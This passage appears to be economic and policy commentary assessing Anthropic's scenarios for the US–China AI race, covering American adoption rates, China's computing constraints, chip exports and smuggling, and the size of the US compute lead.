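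The prediction of unprecedented growth depends on adoption rising very quickly. If the odds that a working-age American uses AI kept growing at their recent 8 per cent a quarter, the share of users would rise from 33 per cent to about 52 per cent by the end of 2028, and many of them would use AI only occasionally. Adoption could speed up if models become much better or easier to install. Anthropic's scenario assumes that government efforts to promote adoption succeed. A longer lead over China would not by itself make American firms reorganise faster.

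In the unfavourable scenario, China has to run AI across its own economy, equip its armed forces and supply data centres abroad, all with far less computing power than the United States. According to Anthropic, China would use American chips at home, whether bought, smuggled or rented, and export its older ones. This could support cheap chatbots, translation or factory quality checks, but hardly large teams of AI agents in most Chinese firms unless China's share of the world's computing power rose a great deal. Military hacking needs much less computing power, so that part of the warning would hold even if China's economy gained little from AI.

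The study that Anthropic cites for tighter controls puts U.S. computing power at about 11 times China's. At the growth rate used above, that is a lag of about 19 months for China, only a few months longer than the present estimate of 15 to 16. The United States may therefore already have a lead in computing capacity about as long as the one Anthropic hopes to reach in models by 2028.

Anthropic also pairs a long lead with fast American adoption, and a short lead with fast Chinese adoption, but other combinations are possible. American models could be two years ahead while American firms use them little, which would give the United States new abilities first but modest growth. Or the lead could stay at a few months while Americans adopt AI faster than the Chinese, which is the combination closest to the situation in 2026.
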